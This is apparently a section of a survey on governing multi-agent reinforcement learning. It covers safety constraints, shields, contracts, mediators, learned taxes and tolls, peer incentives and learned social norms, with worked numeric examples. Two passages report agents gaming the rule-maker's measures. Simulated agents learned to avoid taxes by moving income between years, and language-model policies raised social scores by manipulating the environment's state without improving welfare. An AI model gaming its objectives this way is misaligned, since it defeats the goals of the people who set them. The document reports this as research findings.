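SafeDiSTL divides the blame for a breach in two steps. First, it assigns the team a cost only when a breach becomes worse than any earlier one in the same run. If the package overlaps the obstacle by 0, 2, 1 and 5 cm at four successive moments, the costs are 0, 2, 0 and 3, which add up to the worst breach of 5. It then splits each cost among the robots in proportion to how strongly each robot's action at that moment affected the safety margin over the whole run. If these sensitivities are 6, 3 and 1, the robots are assigned 60%, 30% and 10% of the cost. The multiplier λ still depends on the team's undivided cost.

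The experiment with one obstacle compared three methods. MAPPO ignores the constraint, MAPPO-L adds a penalty for violating it, weighted by λ, and MACPO tries to keep each policy update within the limit.

| Method | Reached the goal | Met the constraint | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| MACPO | 0.0% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| MAPPO-L | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |

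MAPPO broke the safety rule in about nine runs out of ten, but a test that recorded only whether the package arrived would rank it first. SafeDiSTL delivered the package without breaking the rule about four times as often as MAPPO, though it still broke the rule in 18% of runs. With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL obeyed the rule in only 17.4% of runs, compared with 21.2% for MAPPO-L.

Zheng and colleagues also trained a version with the same penalties but equal blame. With one obstacle, it met the constraint in about 75% of runs, but it both met the constraint and delivered the package in at most 5.6%, so dividing the blame carefully mainly helped the robots finish the job. With three obstacles, the equal-blame version met the constraint in up to 71% of runs, largely because the package rarely arrived. In a traffic task, where six regions control how many cars enter a shared centre, one equal-blame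 version completed more trips than SafeDiSTL (79% of MAPPO's total, compared with 71%) and kept the centre within its limit almost as consistently. Careful division of blame seems more worthwhile when agents have to do different things at the same moment than when they can all hold back.

The method needs a simulator that can calculate how a small change in an action affects everything that follows. It also measures only the size of an agent's influence, not its direction, so it can assign as much blame to a robot that pushed the package away from the obstacle as to one that pushed it closer.

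### Coordination graphs with constraints

A team can also look for a safe joint action each time it acts. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues use a coordination graph for this, and give each pair of agents that affect each other two learned values for every combination of their actions. One predicts the pair's future reward and the other its future constraint score, which is negative when the pair is likely to collide. The pair's overall value is

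Q = Q_reward + λ · Q_constraint

Suppose one option has a reward value of 10 and a constraint value of −5, and another has 9 and −1. The first is better when the constraint weight λ is below 0.25, and the second is better when λ is above it. Because the agents learn the two values separately, the operator can change λ after training to make the same agents more or less cautious. If they learned a single combined value, changing λ would require retraining them.

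The agents choose a joint action by exchanging messages. For each action an agent could take, it learns from each of its pairs the value of the partner's best matching action. It adds up these values and picks the action with the highest total. This procedure is exact if the graph has no loops and approximate otherwise. Ten agents form only 45 pairs, compared with millions of joint actions.

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues tested teams of three to ten agents that had to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. At equal safety, the best settings of λ matched or beat the coverage of all five rival methods. With three agents, these settings gave 70–82% coverage and a safety score of 93–99%. When λ was 5 or higher, the agents moved erratically to avoid predicted collisions and sometimes caused new ones, so more caution did not always make them safer. An operator should therefore test the whole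 range of λ before relying on it as a safety control.

The method's theory assumes that each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action. This assumption fails when robots push the same package. The convergence proof also doesn't strictly cover the policy the agents carry out, because the constraint values describe what would happen if the agents ignored the constraint from the next step on.

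### Shields

Rules such as "robots must never collide" need stronger enforcement than a penalty. A shield blocks or replaces an action before it can break a stated safety rule. It does this during training too, so the agents can learn and explore freely among the remaining actions without breaking the rule.

A shield has to block actions before they make breaking a rule unavoidable. A robot speeding towards a wall, for example, may be unable to stop in time even though it hasn't broken a rule yet. The designer starts with all the states that don't break the rule, then removes every state from which no choice of actions is certain to keep the system in the set. Removing some states can make others unsafe, so the designer repeats this until nothing changes. If the starting state is still in the set, the shield can keep the system in the set forever by allowing only actions that are certain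 not to take it outside.

This guarantee holds for every run, whatever the agents have learned, but it depends on an accurate model. The designer needs a finite model that lists which states can follow each joint action. It doesn't need probabilities, because the shield guards against every outcome the model lists. If the model leaves out an outcome, such as a wheel slipping on a wet floor, the guarantee doesn't cover it. Models also grow quickly. Ten robots on a floor with 100 squares have up to 10^20 possible arrangements, so designers have to simplify the model without losing anything that matters for safety.

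### Shields for agents that act separately

Suppose two robots can each enter a narrow doorway or wait, and only entering together is unsafe. A central shield can allow the other three combinations. If each robot has its own shield and the shields can't communicate, each shield must block its robot in case the other one enters, so neither robot is ever allowed through.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) solves this with promises. If the second robot's shield makes it wait, the first robot's shield can let the first robot enter. A contract contains one promise per agent, and the designer certifies the whole contract at once. The promises together must imply the safety rule. From the starting state onward, each agent must also always have at least one permitted action, and every combination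 of permitted actions must keep all the promises. Each agent then enforces its own promise without communicating with the others. A developer can later retrain one agent without a new certificate, as long as its shield stays in place.

In one of their tests, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through to a goal. The safety rule is that the runner must always have a way back. Without promises, a cautious shield has to keep the runner out of the doors, since the others might step off their plates. If the other two agree to a contract in which they promise to stay until the runner reaches the goal, the shield can let the runner through.

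In three of the six test environments, including this one, the safety rule could not be divided into separate shields without promises. In the other three, agents earned more reward with contracts than with ordinary separate shields, and nearly as much as with a central shield. Adalat and colleagues searched up to 12,001 candidate contracts in the largest environments, and up to 390 passed. During training, a selection program tried the certified contracts and favoured those that led to the most reward. It switched contracts only between episodes so that the guarantee always held.

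The guarantee fails if any agent can ignore its shield. Contracts are therefore better suited to a warehouse or a platform that controls access than to public roads. A shield also doesn't ensure progress, since robots that all stand still may satisfy every safety rule.

### Steering by recommendation

A rule-maker that can't block actions may still influence them through information. For example, suppose two drivers meet at a crossing. A driver who goes while the other waits earns 1, a driver who waits earns 0, and if both go they crash and lose 10 each. Without a signal, the only equilibrium in which both drivers behave the same way is for each to go with probability 1/11, and then both earn 0 on average. A traffic light that shows green to one driver at random and red to the other gives them an average of 0.5 each, with no crashes. The light needs no enforcement, because a driver who sees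 red expects the other to go and would lose 10 by going too.

In general, a recommendation enforces itself if, for every action a that it might recommend to agent i and every alternative b,

average of [ r_i(a, others) − r_i(b, others) ], given that i was told a, ≥ 0

where the others follow their own recommendations. Game theorists call a set of recommendations that passes this test a correlated equilibrium.

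In Braess's network, any driver told to avoid the shortcut would get a shorter delay by ignoring the recommendation. Suppose a navigation app asks all drivers to avoid the shortcut, a share f of them comply and split evenly between the old routes, and the rest take the shortcut. Each narrow link then carries 1 − f/2 of the traffic, so the delay is 2 − f/2 for those who comply and 2 − f for those who don't.

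| Share who comply | Delay if you comply | Delay if you take the shortcut | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 25% | 1.88 | 1.75 | 1.78 |
| 50% | 1.75 | 1.50 | 1.63 |
| 100% | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

Every driver, compliant or not, gains when more drivers comply, but each saves f/2 by taking the shortcut. This creates a social dilemma that the app can't remove by giving good advice.

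Q-learners might follow the app for a while because their estimates are wrong. Suppose a driver treats the recommendation as the state and keeps a separate row of Q-values for each message. In the row for "take the upper route", it values that route at −1.5 and the shortcut at −1.6, a figure left over from a congested period, so it complies. If everyone else complies, an exploratory trip on the shortcut has a delay of 1, which raises the shortcut's value to −1.54 at a learning rate of 0.1. A second trip raises it to −1.486, and the driver stops complying. An app that could read the drivers' tables could exploit such errors by sending the message whose row still wrongly favors the intended route, but this would get harder as the drivers learned. A rule-maker should be wary of a steering experiment that ends before the agents have had time to test the advice.

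Exploration also confounds such experiments. If Q-learners have settled on the shortcut but choose a route at random 10% of the time, about 6.7% of them are on the old routes at any moment, which lowers the average delay from 2 to 1.94 even without advice. A fair test compares drivers who get a recommendation with drivers who explore equally often and get none.

Withholding information can work where advice fails. Suppose an accident adds a delay of 2 to the shortcut on half of all days. If the app reports accidents, everyone takes the shortcut on clear days and has a delay of 2. On the other days nobody takes it and the delay is 1.5, so the average is 1.75. If the app reports nothing, drivers expect accidents to add an average delay of 1 to the shortcut. That makes it no better than the old routes even when it is otherwise empty, so they stay off it and the delay is 1.5 every day. All drivers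 are better off without the reports, but only until a rival app starts publishing them.

### Choosing an intervention

The choice depends first on how much harm a single breach could do. If it could injure someone, the rule-maker should look for a shield, which requires a model of only what matters for safety. For collisions, this may be just positions, speeds and braking distances, even if the rest of the task is too complicated to model. If only the total matters, as with energy or noise, a penalty for exceeding a limit takes less work and lets the agents decide where to cut back. One system can use both a shield and a penalty.

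If a hard limit is necessary and there is no reliable model, the rule-maker can set the training limit tighter than the real one. In a task where robots had to stay within a radio range of 3.5 metres of each other, Zheng and colleagues trained them with a limit of 3.325 metres. Such a margin makes breaches rarer, but neither the margin nor testing can rule them out. Even after 500 independent test runs without a breach, the true breach rate could be as high as about 0.6%, at the 95% confidence level. Hard limits are even more difficult for agents built on language models, because nobody can list every message they might send.

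A rule-maker that can't see the agents' payoffs can learn which actions to ban by trying out restrictions, but some of these will be bad, so this approach only suits settings where mistakes are tolerable. Recommendations are the least intrusive option and suit cases where agents would follow them out of self-interest. The rule-maker can check whether they would in the payoff table before building anything.

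Restrictions also reduce the agents' autonomy. Oesterle argues that the rule-maker should choose the lightest restriction that achieves its objective, partly because agents know things about their own needs that the rule-maker doesn't. Oesterle and colleagues measure the loss of autonomy by the share of actions that the rule-maker forbids. When Oesterle penalised a learning rule-maker for this share, it dropped nearly all its restrictions early in training and often never discovered the useful ones. It may therefore be better to find a restriction that works and then loosen it.

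The share of forbidden actions is also a poor measure of what agents lose. Closing the shortcut removes one of three routes and makes every driver faster, while banning a single action could put a seller out of business. Adalat and colleagues note that a stricter contract can help a team earn more, because it makes coordination easier to learn. A better measure is how much each agent's return falls compared with having no rule. This should be reported separately for each agent, since an average could hide the one agent that bears the whole loss.

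## Changing payoffs with taxes, transfers, contracts and mediators

A rule-maker can also leave every action available and change the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose an agent that defects alone must transfer an amount t to the cooperator. If both defect, the transfers cancel out.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | t, 3 − t |
| **Defect** | 3 − t, t | 1, 1 |

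Against a cooperator, an agent earns 2 by cooperating and 3 − t by defecting. Against a defector, it earns t by cooperating and 1 by defecting. If t is more than 1, cooperating is its best choice whatever the other agent does. With t = 1.5, cooperating is better by 0.5 in both cases. The totals in the four cells are still 4, 3, 3 and 2, because the payment only moves reward between the agents. For general returns R, P, S and T, the payment must exceed T − R to remove greed and P − S to remove fear. Both differences are 1 here.

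This calculation assumes that a payment of 1 reduces the defector's reward by 1. If the defector cares only half as much about money, a payment of 1.5 reduces its reward by 0.75, and it still defects. A larger payment would work, but the rule-maker has to know how much larger. Agents that negotiate their own payments can at least judge each offer by their own rewards.

### Formal contracts

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) extended this kind of transfer to Markov games. Its contract is a function θ that assigns each agent a payment, positive or negative, for every state and joint action. The agents' payments always add up to 0.

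1. Before play starts, one agent proposes a contract, which can include a payment for signing.
2. The others accept or reject it. A single rejection cancels the contract, and the agents play the original game.
3. If all accept, agent i's reward at each step becomes R_i(s, a) + θ_i(s, a).

The agents can still take any action, since the contract changes only what they earn. They must commit to the payments in advance. If they could only give each other rewards during play, a self-interested agent would have no reason to pay once the other had cooperated. Promises to act in a certain way are also too weak without payment. In Cleanup, no agent would promise to clean the river, because cleaning earns nothing.

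Christoffersen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts maximizes social welfare. "Subgame-perfect" means that the agents' policies form an equilibrium from every state onwards, which rules out empty threats. In the proof, the proposer picks a joint policy with the highest total return. Any agent that departs from this policy must pay R_max/(1 − γ), the most an agent could earn in the whole game, where R_max is the largest possible reward in one step.

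The proposer also sets the signing payment so that the others only just agree. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent earns 1 without a contract and 2 if both cooperate, so the proposer can charge the other agent 1 for signing. The proposer then ends up with 3 and the other agent with 1, the same as it would earn without a contract. A contract that is best for the group can therefore leave everyone except the proposer no better off. A designer can limit the transfers to make the outcome fairer, but this may lower the total payoff.

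The theorem assumes that every agent observes the full state, that contracts can depend on any state and joint action, and that only one agent makes proposals. A contract doesn't need to observe actions if the next state always reveals who deviated. A fishing contract based only on the remaining stock would not meet this condition, because a low stock doesn't show which boat took the fish. If two agents can make proposals, the best total is no longer guaranteed. An agent may steer the game towards states where it would do well without a contract, so that it can demand more when the other agent proposes one.

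Someone must also enforce the payments. In a simulation, the environment changes the rewards automatically, but a real platform would have to detect deviations and collect the money, perhaps from deposits. With γ = 0.99, the penalty in the proof is 100 times the largest single-step reward, and few agents could deposit that much. Much smaller payments can be enough in practice. In the Cleanup experiments, agents paid each other at most 0.2 per piece of waste removed, when an apple was worth 1.

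The theorem does not rule out harm to outsiders. Sellers could use a contract to enforce a cartel, so a platform should check whom a contract would harm before enforcing it.

### Learning to use contracts

The theorem concerns equilibria, so it doesn't guarantee that learners will find a good contract. Christoffersen and colleagues first trained agents with PPO on the whole game, including the proposal and the vote. This worked in simple games but fell short in Cleanup with four or eight agents, probably because agents respond badly to every contract early in training, so the proposer can't tell which contracts are good.

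The training method, MOCA, uses randomly chosen contracts for the first nine tenths of training. The agents learn how to act under each contract and how much reward to expect. MOCA then freezes this behaviour and trains only how the agents propose contracts and vote on them.

Christoffersen and colleagues tested groups of two, four and eight agents in five games. Agents with contracts reached the best possible total reward in the prisoner's dilemma at every group size. In Cleanup, Commons Harvest and a traffic game, MOCA, their method for learning with contracts, generally matched or beat a central controller that chose all the actions to maximise welfare. The controller can fall short of the optimum because its task becomes much harder to learn as the number of joint actions grows. MOCA did worse than the controller in a public-goods game, especially with more agents. In Commons Harvest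 with two agents, who rarely got in each other's way, selfish learners without contracts did best.

In the traffic game, an ambulance loses 100 per step until it gets past a merge, while each car in front of it loses only 1 per step. The cars would lose a little by holding back, so they have no reason to do it without payment, but the ambulance can compensate them and still gain.

However, the experimenters wrote the terms of each contract by hand, and the agents chose only a single number, such as the penalty in Commons Harvest for taking an apple with fewer than four others nearby. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that this leaves open the harder problem of how an agent or rule-maker would learn what to pay for. The results are good evidence that learners can agree on the size of a payment once somebody has identified the dilemma,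 but weak evidence that they can identify it themselves.

### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that acts for any agent that delegates its action. Its plan is public, so agents know what it would do in every case. For example, a mediator in the prisoner's dilemma might cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone.

| | Cooperate | Defect | Delegate |
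|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Delegate** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating earns the same as defecting if the other agent acts for itself, and 2 instead of 1 if the other agent also delegates, so an agent never loses by delegating. But the incentive is weaker than with a payment of 1.5, because an agent that expects the other to defect gains nothing by delegating. Mutual defection is therefore still an equilibrium.

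A mediator doesn't move reward between agents, so nobody has to fund payments or set their size. But it needs the power to act for the agents, and they have to trust it to follow its plan. Contracts and mediators can both work with agents built on language models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found them more effective than repeated play or reputation.

Ivanov and colleagues trained a mediator by reinforcement learning alongside the agents. When the mediator maximised only the total reward of the agents that delegated to it, some refused to delegate. This can happen in the public-goods fund. If three of the four agents delegate, each unit the mediator contributes returns a total of 1.5 to those three, so it contributes all three units. The three get 1.5 each, while the fourth keeps its unit and gets 2.5. The fourth would get only 2 by delegating, so it refuses.

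The mediator could refuse to contribute unless all four agents delegate, which would leave a lone holdout with 1. But carrying out this threat would also reduce the payoff of each of the three who delegated from 1.5 to 1. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) proposes a mediator that never makes a delegating agent worse off. This avoids such punishments, but it would not stop the fourth agent from free-riding in the fund.

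Ivanov and colleagues instead added constraints to the mediator's training that encourage each agent to delegate and discourage free-riding. They also varied how long agents had to delegate. Longer commitments gave the mediator more power, because agents couldn't leave as soon as defecting became attractive. A rule-maker can also track the share of agents that delegate, since a fall is an early sign that agents see a better option elsewhere.

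### The AI Economist

A rule-maker that doesn't know the right payments can try to learn them. The best-known early attempt was *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), which designed income taxes this way. In its two-level system, agents learn to earn money under a tax while a planner learns to set the tax.

Its main environment was a small simulated economy with four or ten agents. They gathered wood and stone, traded, and built houses, and more skilled builders earned more per house. An agent's utility was

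u = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L

where C is its money, L is the labour it has done, and η = 0.23, so each extra coin adds a little less utility. At the start of each of ten tax years, the planner set a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. The simulation divided the revenue equally among the agents. The planner saw incomes and trades but not skills, much like a real tax authority.

Learning at both levels is unstable, because each tax change makes the agents' learned behavior outdated, and the planner may evaluate a tax before the agents have adapted to it. Early in training, agents that work inefficiently and pay high taxes may also learn to do nothing.

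Zheng and colleagues therefore staged the training:

1. The agents learned without taxes, while the cost of labour rose gradually from a low level.
2. Taxes began with a maximum rate of 10%, which rose over time. The planner chose rates almost at random, so the agents learned to respond to many different taxes.
3. The planner then gradually began to optimise the tax while the agents kept learning.

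They compared the result with no taxes, a simplified US federal income tax and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The formula sets the tax rate at income z to

τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + a(z) · e(z))

G(z) is the average weight that the planner gives to people who earn more than z, and a(z) compares the number of people who earn about z with the number who earn more. The elasticity e(z) measures how strongly income responds to the tax. With G = 0.4, a = 2 and e = 0.87, the tax rate is 0.6/(0.6 + 1.74), or about 26%. Raising e to 3 lowers it to about 9%.

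In a one-step economy that satisfies the formula's assumptions, the AI Economist learned nearly the same tax as the formula gives. In the building economy with four agents, it beat the formula by 8% on a weighted sum of utilities that favoured poorer agents, and by 12% on equality multiplied by total income. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. The learned rates in the four-agent economy were highest in the middle brackets, unlike those of a standard progressive or regressive tax.

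The formula did worse because it assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else's income. In the simulation, a higher rate in the second-highest bracket reduced the incomes of the two least skilled agents. They never earned enough to pay that rate, but the best builder built less and bought fewer materials from them. These effects also largely explain why the formula worked best with an elasticity of about 3, although a standard estimate from the data gave 0.87. Zheng and colleagues used the best-performing value in their comparison, so a poor estimate didn't put the formula at a disadvantage.

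### Tax avoidance and the choice of welfare measure

The agents also learned to lower their tax by moving income between years. Suppose the rate is 40% on the first 100 coins earned in a year and 10% on the rest. An agent that earns 100 in each of two years pays 80 in total. If it earns nothing in one year and 200 in the other, it pays 40 + 10 = 50. This only works if some higher bracket has a lower rate, and Zheng and colleagues did not observe it under the progressive US tax.

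The planner learned alongside agents that were avoiding its tax, so the reported gains already account for this avoidance. That is an advantage over a tax designed as if nobody would change their behaviour. But the planner could only learn to counter forms of avoidance that the simulation allowed, and the simulated agents could not hide income or move abroad.

Agents can also exploit the rule-maker's measure. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes experiments by Gallego in which policies from language models improved their scores on social measures without improving welfare. Some manipulated the environment's state, and others bypassed its normal dynamics. Similarly, if agents in Cleanup could dump waste, a payment for each piece removed would encourage them to dump it and then clean it up. A payment for keeping the river clean would be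 harder to exploit but more difficult to divide among the cleaners.

The best tax also depends on the measure of welfare. The Saez tax always beat the US tax on the weighted sum of utilities, but often lost to it on equality multiplied by income, especially with ten agents. Zheng and colleagues reply that their planner can learn a tax for either measure, but someone still has to choose the measure, and that choice can decide which agents gain.

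### Later tests of learned taxes

More recent work gives reason to doubt that the AI Economist needed such a complicated planner. In *Large Legislative Models*, Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024) replaced everything the planner observed in the building economy with fixed numbers. The planner's performance didn't change, so a tax that never responded to the economy would apparently have done as well.

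They also tried the method in three social dilemmas, including versions of Commons Harvest and Cleanup. In two of them, a simple rule matched or beat it. The rule usually repeated the best policy so far and occasionally tried another at random. Language models needed even fewer trials. The researchers gave GPT-4o mini or Gemini 1.5 Flash a description of the problem and the results of earlier policies, and asked for the next policy to try. These models were small even for 2024, so the success probably came mostly from the simpler set-up.

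Other successors made the simulations larger. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes TaxAI, a 2024 simulator with up to 10,000 households based on US data, where tax avoidance appeared again. In a 2025 study in the same simulator, a learned tax for 1,000 households produced four times as much output per person as the Saez formula and nineteen times as much as the 2022 US tax schedule. Gains this large are not credible as forecasts for a real economy, and suggest that the simulator exaggerates the effects of taxes. Rawat calls the original AI Economist results "suggestive rather than decisive", and that description seems to fit the TaxAI results too.

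### Learned tolls

A planner can avoid much of the instability by changing a payment only after the agents have settled. *Coordinating the Crowd* (Mguni, Sison et al., 2019) does this with tolls. In an inner loop, simulated drivers learn until they reach an equilibrium under the current toll. In an outer loop, the planner records the result and chooses the next toll by Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how results depend on the toll and uses it to pick the most promising value to try next. This method needs few trials, which matters because the drivers have to learn again for each new toll.

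In Braess's network, where a shortcut makes everyone slower, the planner learned a toll that spread traffic evenly. The right toll is easy to calculate for the simple version, where delays range from 1.5 to 2. A toll worth 0.25 units of delay leaves half the drivers on the shortcut, and a toll worth 0.5 empties it, so nobody ends up paying.

Mguni and colleagues also simulated part of London's road network, with 8 junctions and 13 roads. After 150 trials, the planner had found three roads where tolls reduced congestion. In another experiment, they used the method to change where 2,000 agents chose to locate.

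Their theory covers only potential games, where a single function rises whenever an agent improves its own payoff. To simulate the agents, the planner must also know their goals or have a good approximation of them. Both conditions are fairly plausible for commuters who want short journeys, but much less so for competing companies that keep their costs secret.

### Incentives that agents pay each other

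Agents can also pay each other without a planner or a formal contract. Many such methods use payments of a fixed size, which fail if the underlying rewards grow. The DRIVE method of Altmann and colleagues adjusts the payments automatically:

1. An agent that did at least as well as it expected reports its latest reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts the reported reward from its own recent average and sends back the difference.
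3. With two agents, the first adds this difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own.

Suppose a defector keeps earning 3 from a cooperator that earns 0. The cooperator's earnings minus the defector's are −3, so the adjustment leaves the defector with 0 and the cooperator with 3. In effect, the defector pays the cooperator T − S. This is always enough to remove the incentive to defect, because T − S is larger than both T − R, the gain from defecting against a cooperator, and P − S, the gain from defecting against another defector. If every payoff becomes ten times larger, so does the payment.

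Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in four settings with two to twelve agents, while rewards rose steadily, jumped, shrank or fluctuated. A rival method with fixed payments did about as well as DRIVE when rewards were constant, but when rewards changed, it usually lost much of its cooperation and sometimes did worse than learners without incentives. DRIVE maintained cooperation except for brief dips when the fluctuating rewards came close to zero.

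The guarantee holds only if every agent's rewards change in the same way. If only one agent's rewards become ten times larger, perhaps because it reports them in another currency, they can no longer be meaningfully compared with its neighbours' rewards.

DRIVE can also increase the agents' total reward. Suppose one defector earns 3 while three cooperating neighbours earn 0, and only the defector reports its reward. DRIVE subtracts 3 from the defector's reward once but adds 3 to each neighbour's, so the total rises from 3 to 9. This is harmless if the rewards are only training signals, but with real money somebody would have to provide the extra 6.

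Gemp and colleagues raise the same objection to several earlier methods, and their own method avoids it. Each agent divides its reward into shares for itself and the others. The shares always add up to 1, so sharing doesn't change the total reward. Agents start by keeping 99% and adjust their shares when their results get worse. In Cleanup, this raised both the group's total return and the agents' individual returns, and the agents took turns cleaning. When agents were trained only to maximise the total, two of the five did all the cleaning and received no reward.

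When agents have private information about their payoffs, however, no mechanism can always balance its budget while also achieving the highest total payoff, attracting willing participants and giving them no reason to deviate. This follows from the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which Gemp and colleagues cite. The theorem on formal contracts gives a stronger guarantee only because it assumes that no relevant information is hidden.

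Incentives between agents also depend on honest reports. Under DRIVE, an agent could send false differences to impose unjustified penalties on its neighbours, and if all agents ignored the procedure, they would learn without incentives. A platform could instead calculate the incentives from its own records, which would work best where it can observe the whole reward. A marketplace, for example, has records of what each seller earns from sales but usually not of what the goods cost, so a seller could still misstate its profit.

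## Cooperation enforced by the agents themselves

Taxes, contracts and mediators all need someone with the power to collect payments or act for the agents. Agents that expect to meet again can sometimes cooperate without such an authority, because each can punish the other for defecting.

### When repetition is enough

Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma, and after each round they play again with probability w. Both cooperate until the other defects, and then defect forever. Game theorists call this rule grim trigger. An agent that always cooperates expects

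2 + 2w + 2w² + … = 2/(1 − w)

An agent that defects now earns 3 once and then 1 in every later round, for a total of 3 + w/(1 − w). Cooperating is at least as good if 2 ≥ 3(1 − w) + w, or w ≥ 1/2. Defecting gains 1 now and loses 1 in each later round, so the agents must expect at least one more round on average. For general returns, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P).

Agents can sustain cooperation only if they don't know which round is the last. If they knew, they would defect in that round, so they would have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before it, and so on back to the first. An agent's discount factor γ also matters, because it multiplies w, the probability of another round. With γ = 0.9 and w = 0.5, the product is 0.45, which is too low to sustain cooperation.

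Permanent punishment also means that a single mistake ends cooperation for good. If each agent makes a mistake in 1% of its moves, cooperation lasts about 50 rounds on average. A shorter punishment lets cooperation resume but requires a higher w. If both agents defect for three rounds and then return to cooperating, w must be at least 0.54. If they defect for two rounds, it must be at least 0.62.

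### Why learners miss this equilibrium

Permanent defection is still an equilibrium of the repeated game, as Tewolde and colleagues point out, and independent learners tend to end up there. In this payoff table, a partner's cooperation is always worth 2 to an agent, and its own cooperation always costs it 1. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability a if the agent cooperated in the last round, and b if it defected. Cooperating then costs 1 now and gains 2w(a − b) in the next round, so it pays only if

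a − b > 1/(2w)

A partner that plays tit-for-tat, copying the agent's last move, has a − b = 1, and the threshold for w is again 1/2. But an untrained partner acts almost at random whatever the agent did, so a − b is close to 0 and defecting earns a higher reward. Both agents learn to defect before either has learned to reciprocate. After that, an agent that cooperates alone loses 1.

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained 50 pairs of independent learners on this game with a discount factor of 0.96, far above the threshold. The agents earned an average of 1.02 a round on the payoff scale used here, almost exactly the payoff for mutual defection.

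### Reputation and second-order free-riders

Agents that rarely meet the same partner twice can still punish each other if they can see how a new partner treated others. The threshold is the same, except that w is now the probability of playing again with anyone.

The record has to show each agent's past moves, whom it defected against, and what that partner had done before. Suppose it lists only past moves, and agents refuse to cooperate with anyone who has defected. An agent that punishes a defector by defecting then looks like a defector itself and loses 1 in every later round. If w is above 1/2, it does better by cooperating with the defector. With the fuller record, agents can excuse justified punishment and shun those who fail to punish. This rule is harder to follow, and the language models tested by Tewolde and colleagues cooperated slightly less when they saw the fuller record.

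*Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions* (Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010) calls cooperators who don't punish defectors second-order free-riders. In the public-goods fund, a fine of 0.6 makes a lone defector contribute, which raises the other three agents' payoffs from 1.5 to 2 a round. If imposing the fine lowers the punisher's payoff by 0.3, each of the three would rather another did it, because they all benefit from the extra contribution whoever punishes.

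Punishment is therefore a public good too, as *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (2014) explains. Agents can also stop being willing to punish once cooperation is established. When all four agents contribute, those that would punish a defector earn the same as those that wouldn't, so their rewards give them no incentive to remain willing.

### Norms learned from sanctions

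A developer can get round this problem by giving agents a reason of their own to punish. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, did this without telling the agents what to punish. Their design has three parts:

- **A public record.** Whenever one agent is in range to hit another with a punishing beam, the record stores what the first agent saw and whether it fired. All agents can read the whole record, but not each other's rewards or policies.
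- **A classifier.** Each agent trains a neural network on the record to predict whether the group would punish what it is now looking at.
- **A motive to punish with the group.** An agent gets a bonus for firing when its classifier gives a probability of at least 50% that the group would punish, and a penalty for firing otherwise. In the main experiments the penalty was twice the bonus. An agent that doesn't fire gets neither.

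Vinitsky and colleagues tested the design in two games where agents have to agree on one of several ways to cooperate. In the first, they can plant red, green or blue berries, and each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers. Half the agents get double reward from red berries and the other half from green, and every agent has an incentive to eat rather than plant. The second is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, where apples grow only if the agents clean up one kind more than the other. In both games an agent's colour shows what work it did last, so free-riders are easy to spot.

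These agents were better than ordinary learners at settling on one berry colour or one kind of pollution, and they earned more in both games, even after subtracting the reward they lost by being punished. They punished others about as often as ordinary learners did in the berry game and more often in Cleanup, so the gain came from their choice of whom to punish.

In the Cleanup game, agents that could learn only from sanctions they witnessed themselves did better than ordinary learners but worse than agents with the public record. When the classifiers kept learning throughout training, instead of stopping after 50 million steps, the group's return rose early and then fell. One possible reason is that once nobody breaks a rule, the classifier gets no more examples of punishment and may forget the rule.

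The study's main limitation is that the experimenters built in the motive to punish. It is good evidence that a public record helps agents with this motive, but it gives no reason to expect that publishing sanctions will make purely self-interested agents start punishing.

### How a harmful or pointless norm becomes stable

In some runs of the berry game, the agents settled on planting blue, which none of them preferred. If agents happen to plant blue early on and punish free-riders, the classifiers learn to label planting blue as approved. An agent that then plants red is punished, and one that punishes blue planters is penalized for punishing against the group.

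The same can happen with almost any rule. Suppose a rule lowers each agent's payoff by 0.3 a round and helps nobody. Obeying it is still the best choice if breaking it brings an expected penalty of 0.6, and the penalties continue if agents also punish those who fail to impose them. These incentives don't depend on whether the rule benefits the group. *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms* finds something similar in an evolutionary model, where harmful norms are as likely to evolve as beneficial ones.

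Pointless rules can be useful, though. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) calls them "silly rules" and shows that groups with more of them achieve higher payoffs if the rules impose no burden. Serious violations may be rare, so a newcomer has few chances to see whether the group enforces its important rules. Frequent enforcement of a dress code gives the newcomer more evidence. This argument weakens as the rules become more burdensome to follow and enforce.

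Silly rules are also useful for testing whether language models learn norms from a community. A model may follow a sensible norm because it was in the training data, so *Reading the Room* (2026) uses 48 invented norms, such as replacing "because" with "brimble", that a model can learn only from the community that enforces them.

### Opponent shaping

An agent can also try to change what its partner learns. Foerster and colleagues' LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), the best-known early method, illustrates this clearly, though it is now mainly of historical interest.

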